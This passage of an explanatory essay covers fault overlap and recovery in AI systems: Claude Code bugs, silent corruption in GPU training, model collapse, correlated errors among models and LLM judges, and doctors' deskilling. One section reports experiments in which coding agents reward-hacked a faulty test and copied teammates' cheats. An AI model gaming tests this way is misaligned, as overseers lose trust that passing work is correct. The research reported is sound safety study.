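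The second change, in effect from 26 March, was meant to make Claude Code delete old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The bug probably also used up customers' usage limits faster, which looked like a separate problem. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

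On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Going by the dates, only the first two of these changes overlapped, for 12 days, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes all three as overlapping. The third began six days after the second was fixed. To a user, the three would still have looked like one long decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, before the caching bug existed, so the causes changed while engineers were looking for them. The lower reasoning setting was also an obvious explanation for any complaint that Claude seemed less intelligent, although Anthropic doesn't say that this misled anyone.

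Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One was a test of message queuing that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version customers were using. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

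The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may shorten this kind of search, but the reviewer had an easier task than the original engineers because someone had already picked out the right piece of code.

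### Easier to notice, harder to explain

In the disk model, the second fault exposes the first because the system then has to read the surviving disks. GitLab's engineers similarly discovered that their backup storage was empty when they needed to restore from it. In both cases, the discovery comes too late to prevent the loss, but the cause is clear.

At Anthropic, the second fault often did the reverse, making the first harder to identify. A disk error has an address, and a checksum can show which copy is wrong. The bugs in Claude all appeared as poor answers, which even a model with no bugs sometimes gives, and a poor answer doesn't show which bug produced it. Engineers could not test a suspected cause by switching it off and seeing whether the complaints stopped, because the other faults would have kept producing them.

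The change of 29 August probably made detection more likely and slowed repair, which includes diagnosis. The reliability models assume that average repair time does not depend on how many other faults are present. If a second fault makes the first harder to diagnose, repair takes longer and the window of vulnerability grows.

The evidence for this effect is mostly the engineers' own judgement. Nobody can rerun August 2025 with only one bug to see how much sooner they would have found it. The evidence from the spring case is somewhat stronger because Anthropic identified a specific change that suppressed a specific bug.

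OpenAI had a comparable experience with Codex, its coding agent. After complaints in autumn 2025, a team spent a week testing possible causes one at a time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems rather than one large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when the program had summarised a long conversation several times. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team removed more than 60 optional settings and moved all OpenAI staff to the version that customers used.

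One fault went unidentified throughout the October investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch later traced it to a release of 1 October 2025. Codex was silently removing the settings that tell other programs where to find certain software libraries. Those programs then fell back on slower substitutes, and one test calculation took eleven times as long. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI merged the fix the next day.

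Finding several real problems may have made the team less inclined to look for more. But this fault affected only some users' setups and occurred before most of the program's logging had started, so it would have been hard to find even if it had been the only one.

### Work already done with bad answers

Anthropic reversed every one of these changes. The overlapping faults did not threaten its ability to restore the service, because its earlier code and the models were intact. But the reversals could not undo what customers had done with Claude's answers in the meantime.

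In the 2025 case, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the routing fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The damage was probably slight for most users, and many of the mistakes would have been obvious, such as a Thai word in an English sentence or a syntax error, which usually stops code from running. But a poorly reasoned change to a program can run without errors and cause trouble months later. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people can correct a bad answer in conversation, whereas in an automated pipeline the fault may not show until three tasks later.

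Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they have recovery points, but it is hard to know which one to use. Going back to the version of 4 August would remove any bad code, along with a month of good work. To remove only the bad code, a team needs to know which answers were affected.

The published dates sometimes help customers identify affected work. A team could review sessions between 26 March and 10 April 2026 that had been idle for more than an hour, because only those could have triggered the caching bug. The routing fault is harder to trace because customers had no obvious way to tell which server had handled a request. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems gives customers a way to identify the affected answers. In April 2026, the company reset usage limits for all subscribers, which gave them more requests but did not fix code they had already accepted.

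## Training studies: hidden corruption and the loss of clean recovery points

Developers who train and update models face a problem similar to that of the customers deciding which version of their code to trust. During training, they regularly save checkpoints, which contain the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and everything else they need to resume. If something goes wrong, they load an earlier checkpoint and continue. This works only if a checkpoint from before the fault still exists and they can identify it.

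### How one wrong number spreads

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong but valid number without reporting an error. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but most of these errors arise while the chip is calculating.

A large language model trains on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model. At every step, each GPU processes its share of the training text and calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The GPUs then average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy.

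If 999 GPUs compute an increase of 0.001 for a parameter and a faulty one computes an increase of 1,000, the average is about 1, and all 1,000 copies of the model receive the wrong change. Comparing the copies afterwards doesn't reveal the error because they still agree. Wang (2026) points out in *SCOUT* that the average no longer shows which GPU was at fault.

The next checkpoint then contains the damaged parameters. Its checksum is correct because the storage system saved exactly what it received, so the audits that protected Baker and colleagues' disks would not detect this fault.

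### How many checkpoints to keep

Checkpoints take up a lot of space, so training systems often delete old ones as they save new ones. Suppose a system saves one every C hours and keeps the latest k. If an error goes unnoticed for longer than kC hours, the system will have deleted every checkpoint saved before the error. Routine deletion therefore removes the means of recovery without the second fault that the double-fault formula requires.

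If the detection latency is exponentially distributed with a mean of m hours, the chance that no clean checkpoint remains is about e^(−kC/m). The table gives this chance for hourly checkpoints.

| Checkpoints kept | Mean latency of 12 hours | Mean latency of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13.5% | 37% |
| 72 | 0.25% | 5% |

These are the chances for each error, assuming it occurs just after a checkpoint. If it occurs just before one, the figures for a 12-hour latency rise slightly, to 14.7% and 0.27%. Keeping 24 checkpoints three hours apart would give about the same protection as keeping 72 hourly ones, but engineers might have to repeat up to three hours of clean work instead of one.

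The exponential distribution may underestimate the risk because it makes very long latencies rare. If one error in ten is detected only in an evaluation months later, then even with 72 hourly checkpoints there is at least a 10% chance that none is clean.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated this risk for long jobs on supercomputers. They call a failure "irrecoverable" when no valid checkpoint remains, although the job can still restart from the beginning. In their main example, an error occurs every 8.76 hours on average and takes about 18 minutes to detect. The job needs ten days of work, and the machine keeps three checkpoints, each taking ten minutes to save.

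The most efficient interval between checkpoints is then about 100 minutes, and the chance of an irrecoverable failure during the job is about 1 in 2,600. If engineers make saving and restoring ten times faster, the most efficient interval falls to less than 35 minutes. Three checkpoints then cover much less time, and the risk rises to about 1 in 2. This is an upper bound, because the formula assumes that every error occurs just before a checkpoint. Averaging over all moments when an error could occur gives about 28%, which is still far too high. Aupy and colleagues calculate that waiting nearly two hours between checkpoints would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, but the machine would waste 15% of its time instead of just under 10%.

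They also found that if the machine can keep every checkpoint, the most efficient interval hardly depends on detection latency. Late detection adds the same time per error whatever the interval. Engineers who choose an interval only for speed could therefore overlook the latency.

These calculations assume that engineers can tell when the error occurred. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) warns that this is often impossible, so they may not know which checkpoint, if any, is valid. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) explains that keeping two checkpoints is enough if detection never takes longer than one checkpoint interval, because engineers can go back to the older one when the newer one is in doubt.

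Aupy and colleagues' more general solution is to check the state of the calculation immediately before saving a checkpoint. The latest verified checkpoint is then always correct, so there is no risk of an irrecoverable failure. This guarantee depends on the check catching every error, and such a check is difficult to build for a language model.

### How often chips corrupt training

Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts that at 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions. Both figures count only corruption that led to an interruption, so they leave out any that went unnoticed. Google estimated that silent corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two.

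Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They ran a detection system called AEGIS during training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job using 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused visible training failures, so engineers who relied on such failures to detect incidents would have noticed one about every seven weeks.

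AEGIS doesn't check every calculation, and other tests found one more faulty GPU. As engineers removed the faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

Testing the hardware beforehand would not have been enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, many of which failed only on particular calculations or ranges of numbers.

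Zheng and colleagues also estimated how many checkpoints a defective GPU damages before its effect shows in the training loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch. They estimated roughly one checkpoint if the effect shows about once in 100 steps, and ten or more if it shows once in 10,000 steps. In the second case, a system that keeps only the last five checkpoints would have no clean one left.

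Watching the loss is also unreliable. When the researchers injected errors, loss monitoring detected only 16% of them and took an average of 127 steps to detect those. Their system, SDCHunter, detected 91% after an average of three steps, but in production it runs only when something already looks wrong.

### Whether training absorbs the damage

A damaged checkpoint may still contain a good model. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software gave identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the hardware.

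When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on all the machines, but the parameters gradually drifted apart. They drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, even though some machines made far more errors than others. The researchers suggest that the errors only pushed training onto a different path, and the differences then grew on their own.

Training that diverges from a healthy run does not necessarily produce a worse model. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty hardware were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order.

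The exception was a model that scored zero on one set of questions after its loss jumped near the end of training. Models trained on two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the same task but had time to recover. An error that training would normally correct may therefore be serious if it happens just before release.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) controlled where the damage started by flipping bits during matrix multiplications. Most of the flips left the final loss close to normal, although the parameters always changed. The harmful flips were in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size, and almost all occurred while the GPU was calculating gradients. Repeating the latest training step repaired the damage effectively, but only if the error is detected before training moves on.

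Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the most lasting damage can be the hardest to see. Errors in calculating how strongly each word influences the others changed the loss only slightly at first, but changed it the most by the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the processing of text often caused larger initial jumps that faded.

Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors in processing the text had little lasting effect. The amount of damage may explain the difference, since Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps, in models with fewer than 150 million parameters. Both teams injected far more errors than a developer would normally expect, so their results are better for comparing types of error than for estimating the risk to a real model.

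*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) studied permanent defects, which can cause repeated errors. Across 7,664 training runs, models withstood infrequent errors, but moderate error rates in some circuits and number formats made training diverge, meaning the model stopped learning and got much worse. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an IEEE Micro article based on real faulty hardware, found that the harm also depended on how stable training already was.

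None of the 7,664 runs tested a double fault. Tyagi and colleagues allowed only one defect at a time, reasoning that interactions between defects are relatively rare.

### Certifying a checkpoint

SCOUT, the system Wang describes, looks for faulty GPUs by comparing those that do equivalent work. Large models are usually split across several GPUs, and training runs many copies of this arrangement, so several GPUs hold the same part of the model. In the published examples Wang lists, these groups of equivalent GPUs range in size from 6 to 192.

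Between training steps, SCOUT gives every GPU in a group the same inputs and random numbers and has each one recalculate the same part of the model. Each GPU reduces its result to a short signature. If more than half of the signatures agree, SCOUT reports the GPUs whose signatures differ. Two GPUs can reveal a disagreement, but identifying the faulty one takes at least three. In one example, Wang estimates that the checks would add about 0.3% to training time.

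SCOUT uses these checks to decide which checkpoints to trust. For many models, it certifies a checkpoint saved after a clean check. It is more cautious with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only a few of their many parts. The amount of data reaching each part varies, and some faults appear only with certain amounts. SCOUT therefore works through a catalogue of test cases in rounds:

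| Event | What SCOUT does |
|---|---|
| The first round finishes with no errors | saves checkpoint A as a candidate |
| The second round finishes with no errors | certifies A and saves checkpoint B as a candidate |
| The third round finds corruption | restores A |

The second round is necessary because a fault could start partway through the first, after SCOUT has run the test that would have revealed it, and corrupt checkpoint A. Restoring A in the third round loses between one and two rounds of work. SCOUT keeps its last certified checkpoint until it has a newer one, which avoids the problem of automatic deletion as long as the certificate is right.

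In tests on 16 GPUs, SCOUT rejected the contaminated checkpoints and restored the previous state exactly. Wang injected the errors with software and says the results don't show how many physical faults SCOUT would catch.

A certificate can also be wrong. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If a GPU failed one check in 50, it would still have an 82% chance of passing ten checks in a row. It could corrupt a training step between checks, and the averaging would spread the damage to every copy. The next check would start from the same damaged parameters on every GPU, so the results would match. SCOUT can find a GPU that is still making errors, but a clean check doesn't prove that earlier training was correct.

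The majority vote also requires most GPUs in a group to be healthy. Wang cites *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) as evidence that they usually are. According to Wang, the paper reports that machines normally fail independently and that a 9,600-GPU job typically has only one or two faulty machines. Zheng and colleagues also describe GPU defects as rare and independent of one another.

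This is good evidence that a majority of GPUs will rarely fail together, although both sources come from ByteDance. The evidence does not extend to software bugs. If the same bug makes every GPU calculate the same wrong answer, their results match and SCOUT detects no error, a limitation Wang acknowledges.

Repeated errors on one GPU are not independent either. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred, and the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed all its offline tests after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later. If engineers restore a clean checkpoint but leave the faulty GPU in the job, that GPU may soon corrupt the next checkpoint.

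### Models trained on model output

Clean recovery points can also disappear from the training data. If a company trains each new model partly on text that an earlier model wrote, errors in the earlier model can pass to the new one, even if the hardware works perfectly.

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained successive models on the output of earlier ones, and quality declined, with rare kinds of content disappearing first. They called this model collapse.

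A simple statistical example shows why this happens. Suppose the first model estimates an average from 1,000 real measurements, then generates 1,000 artificial measurements around its estimate. The second model estimates the average from those, so its estimate includes the first model's error plus a new chance error. If every generation uses only the previous one's output, the expected squared error grows by the same amount each time.

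Now suppose every generation also keeps all the earlier data. The second model's new error affects only half of its data, so it adds a quarter as much to the expected squared error as the first model's did. The third adds a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on. The total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's expected squared error.

| Generation | Squared error if each generation replaces the data | Squared error if the data accumulate |
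|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in experiments with generative models. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely the 1.64 limit applies. By the hundredth generation in the example, only 1% of the data is real, yet the error has almost stopped growing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under full replacement in a simple statistical setting, but says that keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

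*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025) separates results about error that grows without limit from the stricter view that any synthetic data causes serious degradation. In the example above, accumulation stops the growth in error, but the later models remain worse than one trained on the real data alone.

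The kind of synthetic data matters too. The artificial measurements in the example are centred on the previous estimate, so their errors are random. *Strong Model Collapse* covers any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. If a fixed share of the data is wrong in the same direction, adding more of the same mixture won't average the error away.

More recently, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulating real data and keeping its share high enough as two of the ways to limit the damage. Recovery is easier if developers store the original data separately and record where everything else came from, because they can then leave out suspect material and retrain. If they keep only an unlabeled mixture, the real data may still prevent runaway collapse, but they can't easily return to a clean set.

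The retention problem can also affect training data. Suppose a company retrains its model every month on the last 12 months of records and deletes anything older. If the model's own output began to enter those records 13 months ago, the company no longer has a clean month of data. Its archived models may be intact, but it can't use its stored records to train a clean replacement.

### When an old model is worth restoring

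Rollback is safest during a training run on a fixed dataset, because the developer can restart from the beginning even if every checkpoint is damaged. Restarting could waste months of work and a lot of money, but it recovers the model as long as the data and training software survive.

Engineers can also restore a deployed model to an archived version if that version predates the fault, still works with the current software and suits present conditions. They need to test that they can load and run it, because untested backups may be missing, as happened at GitLab. Protecting the archive from the automatic deletion of routine checkpoints preserves the old model but doesn't keep it up to date.

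Suppose a bad update raises the error rate of the bank's fraud model from 5% to 8%. Each archived version had an error rate of 5% when it was new, but that rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week as fraud changes.

| Age of the newest clean version | Its error rate today | Effect of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6% | an improvement on the faulty model |
| 12 weeks | 8% | no difference |
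| 20 weeks | 10% | worse than the faulty model |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a second problem with late detection. The longer the bad update goes unnoticed, the older the newest clean version becomes and the less useful it is to restore, and by 12 weeks the bank's backup no longer helps even though it is intact.

If the original problem was drift, an older version usually won't help, because it tends to fit present conditions even less well. The bank could still start from an archived model and train it on recent payments with correct labels.

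## Studies of dependence: whether AI systems and their fallbacks fail separately

An archived model usually has many of the same weaknesses as the model it replaces, because the same company built both from similar data. This matters because the double-fault calculations multiply the chance of one failure by the chance of another, which is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other. Disks that wear out separately are fairly close to independent, but two programs that contain the same mistake will both fail every time an input triggers it.

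### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Running identical copies of a program gives no protection against a programming mistake. N-version programming instead has separate teams write their own versions from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

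Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and checked the results against a thoroughly tested reference program.

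Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed in every one of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to fail together less than once.

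The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and a co-author of the taxonomy of faults and failures described earlier. Avižienis and several former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted was identical.

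In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. Two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote fails whenever most of the programs do. Their critics had not published a test of how often programs failed together. According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics later ran such a test on 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that spare hardware relies on parts wearing out independently, and that the same independence can't be assumed for design faults.

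Knight and Leveson argued more convincingly than their critics that separately written programs do not fail independently, but they did not claim that voting is useless. Their programs failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and a vote among three failed in about 40, which made failures roughly 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one case per million, an improvement of several hundredfold.

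### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

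The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

Faulty programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same cases. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 such pairs, and 87 of them did. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. This threefold reduction is much smaller than the one in 1986.

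Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was under 30% of what independence would have given. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

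### Models that give the same wrong answer

A company that switches to a second language model when the first one fails needs to know whether the second would fail on the same requests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made matching errors more often, even when the models came from different companies.

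Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will appear to make the same mistake. The measure also includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. The measure is more relevant to detection, because comparing two models can't expose an error if both give the same wrong answer.

Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

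Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint failure more directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then n judges carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

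effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation (r) of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

Kohli used questions on which people often disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible interpretations. But people scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting. The errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates of a quantity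 from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced with better ones. Newer models make fewer errors, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the errors that remain will be more alike.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Similar errors can also delay detection when one language model judges another's answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by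 51% to 41%.

If a judge makes the same mistake as the model it checks, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Checking more often doesn't help, because the judge is likely to pass the same error each time. Detection latency then depends on some other check, such as a customer's complaint.

Choosing a judge from another company does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a more decisive one helped. Replacing a judge's verdict with that of the least similar setup raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the most similar. The comparison covers only six setups, but it suggests that a company should measure how much two models' errors overlap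 instead of inferring it from the models' names. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes, which is difficult if a provider updates its model without notice.

### When one agent's failure causes another's

Models can fail together because they share a weakness, but agents that read one another's work can also spread failures to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. They could submit honest code, report the test, or break their instructions by writing code just to pass it, a form of cheating called reward hacking.

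In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

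Detecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected" in the record, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one copied it, because they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. In the disk models, a fault stops causing trouble once someone repairs it. Here, repair would have to include removing the bad example from the record, or at least warning other agents about it. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one warned them. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

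Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

A replacement agent's independence seems to depend on what it inherits from the first agent. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued the same conversation. Agents that started with an empty record cheated 32% of the time, and fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

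The experiments show that a backup agent may not be a separate fallback if it reads everything the failed agent wrote. They can't show how often this happens in deployed systems, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that code could pass only by cheating.

### People as the fallback

If no other model is safe to use, a person may have to take over. People's errors overlap less with one another's than models' errors do, but a human fallback creates another kind of dependence. A reliable AI system could weaken that fallback, because someone who works with the system every day may get worse at working without it.

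Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps (growths that can become cancerous), which they then used on some days and not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

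| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (precancerous polyp) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Chance would not easily explain the fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Lost skill is a plausible cause, since doctors may look less carefully once they expect the software to point things out.

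But other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with more room for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for polyps in each patient, though the researchers had no record of this, and the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Either explanation would fit the last row of the table, where the rate with AI is below the earlier rate. The rate also fell by 15 points among the five female doctors but by only about three points among the 14 men, a drop that could be chance.

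Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect in a later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
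|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' true rate could still have fallen to about 23%, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one.

The studies also measured performance without AI at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial measured performance over a long period after AI had been removed. For the experienced doctors, colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about four months after those with AI. The Norwegian averages could therefore fail to show an initial drop in skill that later reversed. But the first few days matter most when an AI system fails unexpectedly and doctors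 have to take over.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but they warn that doctors may have improved with experience over that time. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent, which seems fair. A hospital that wants to know whether its fallback still works would have to measure its doctors' detection without AI from time to time.

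### When the world changes for every component at once

Data drift can weaken a model, its backup and the system meant to detect the problem at once. In the bank example, even if no update breaks the hand-written rules, drift could weaken them because they were written to catch last year's large fraudulent purchases.

| Part of the system | What it relies on | Effect when thieves switch to many small purchases |
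|---|---|---|
| Current model | last year's fraud | misses much of the new fraud |
| Archived model | fraud from an earlier year | probably misses at least as much |
| Hand-written rules | limits on large, unusual purchases | rarely stop a payment |
| Monitor of disputed payments | customers who notice fraud and report it | responds late, because people overlook small charges |

Every component works as designed, so a test that checks only whether the fallback runs would pass. Repairing the rules more quickly after a software update would not help either, because one change made all four less useful from the same day. Investigating a random sample of payments, the remedy suggested earlier for missing labels, would help the bank find the problem and train a new model, because it doesn't depend on customers noticing a charge.

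The studies of shared errors help explain why this could happen with two language models. Suppose both models incorrectly answer half of the difficult requests of a certain kind and 2% of all other requests. If those difficult requests rise from 2% to 10% of the total, each model's error rate rises from about 3% to 6.8%. If the second model were good at those requests, switching to it would solve the problem.

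We don't know how often drift weakens a deployed model and its fallback together. Incident records usually describe the component that failed and contain little information about how well the fallback would have performed at the time.

### What faster detection can't remove

A simple calculation shows how much shared causes matter. Suppose a model and its fallback each fail once a year on average, and 10% of those failures come from a cause that disables both. Shared failures then happen 0.1 times a year. Each component also fails 0.9 times a year on its own, and either one can fail first. If the window of vulnerability lasts T days and is short compared with a year:

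double failures per year ≈ 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × T/365

With a window of 31 days, this gives 0.1 + 0.14, or about 0.24 double failures a year. Cutting the window to one day reduces the second term to 0.004, so the total is about 0.10. Even instant detection and repair would leave the first term at 0.1, because those failures happen at the same time.

Baker and colleagues' correlation factor leads to a different conclusion because it makes the second fault arrive sooner after the first but always leaves some time between them. The number of double failures is 2T/365 divided by the factor, so halving the window T halves that number. A factor of about 0.7 gives the same result as the 10% model at 31 days, which makes the two easier to compare.

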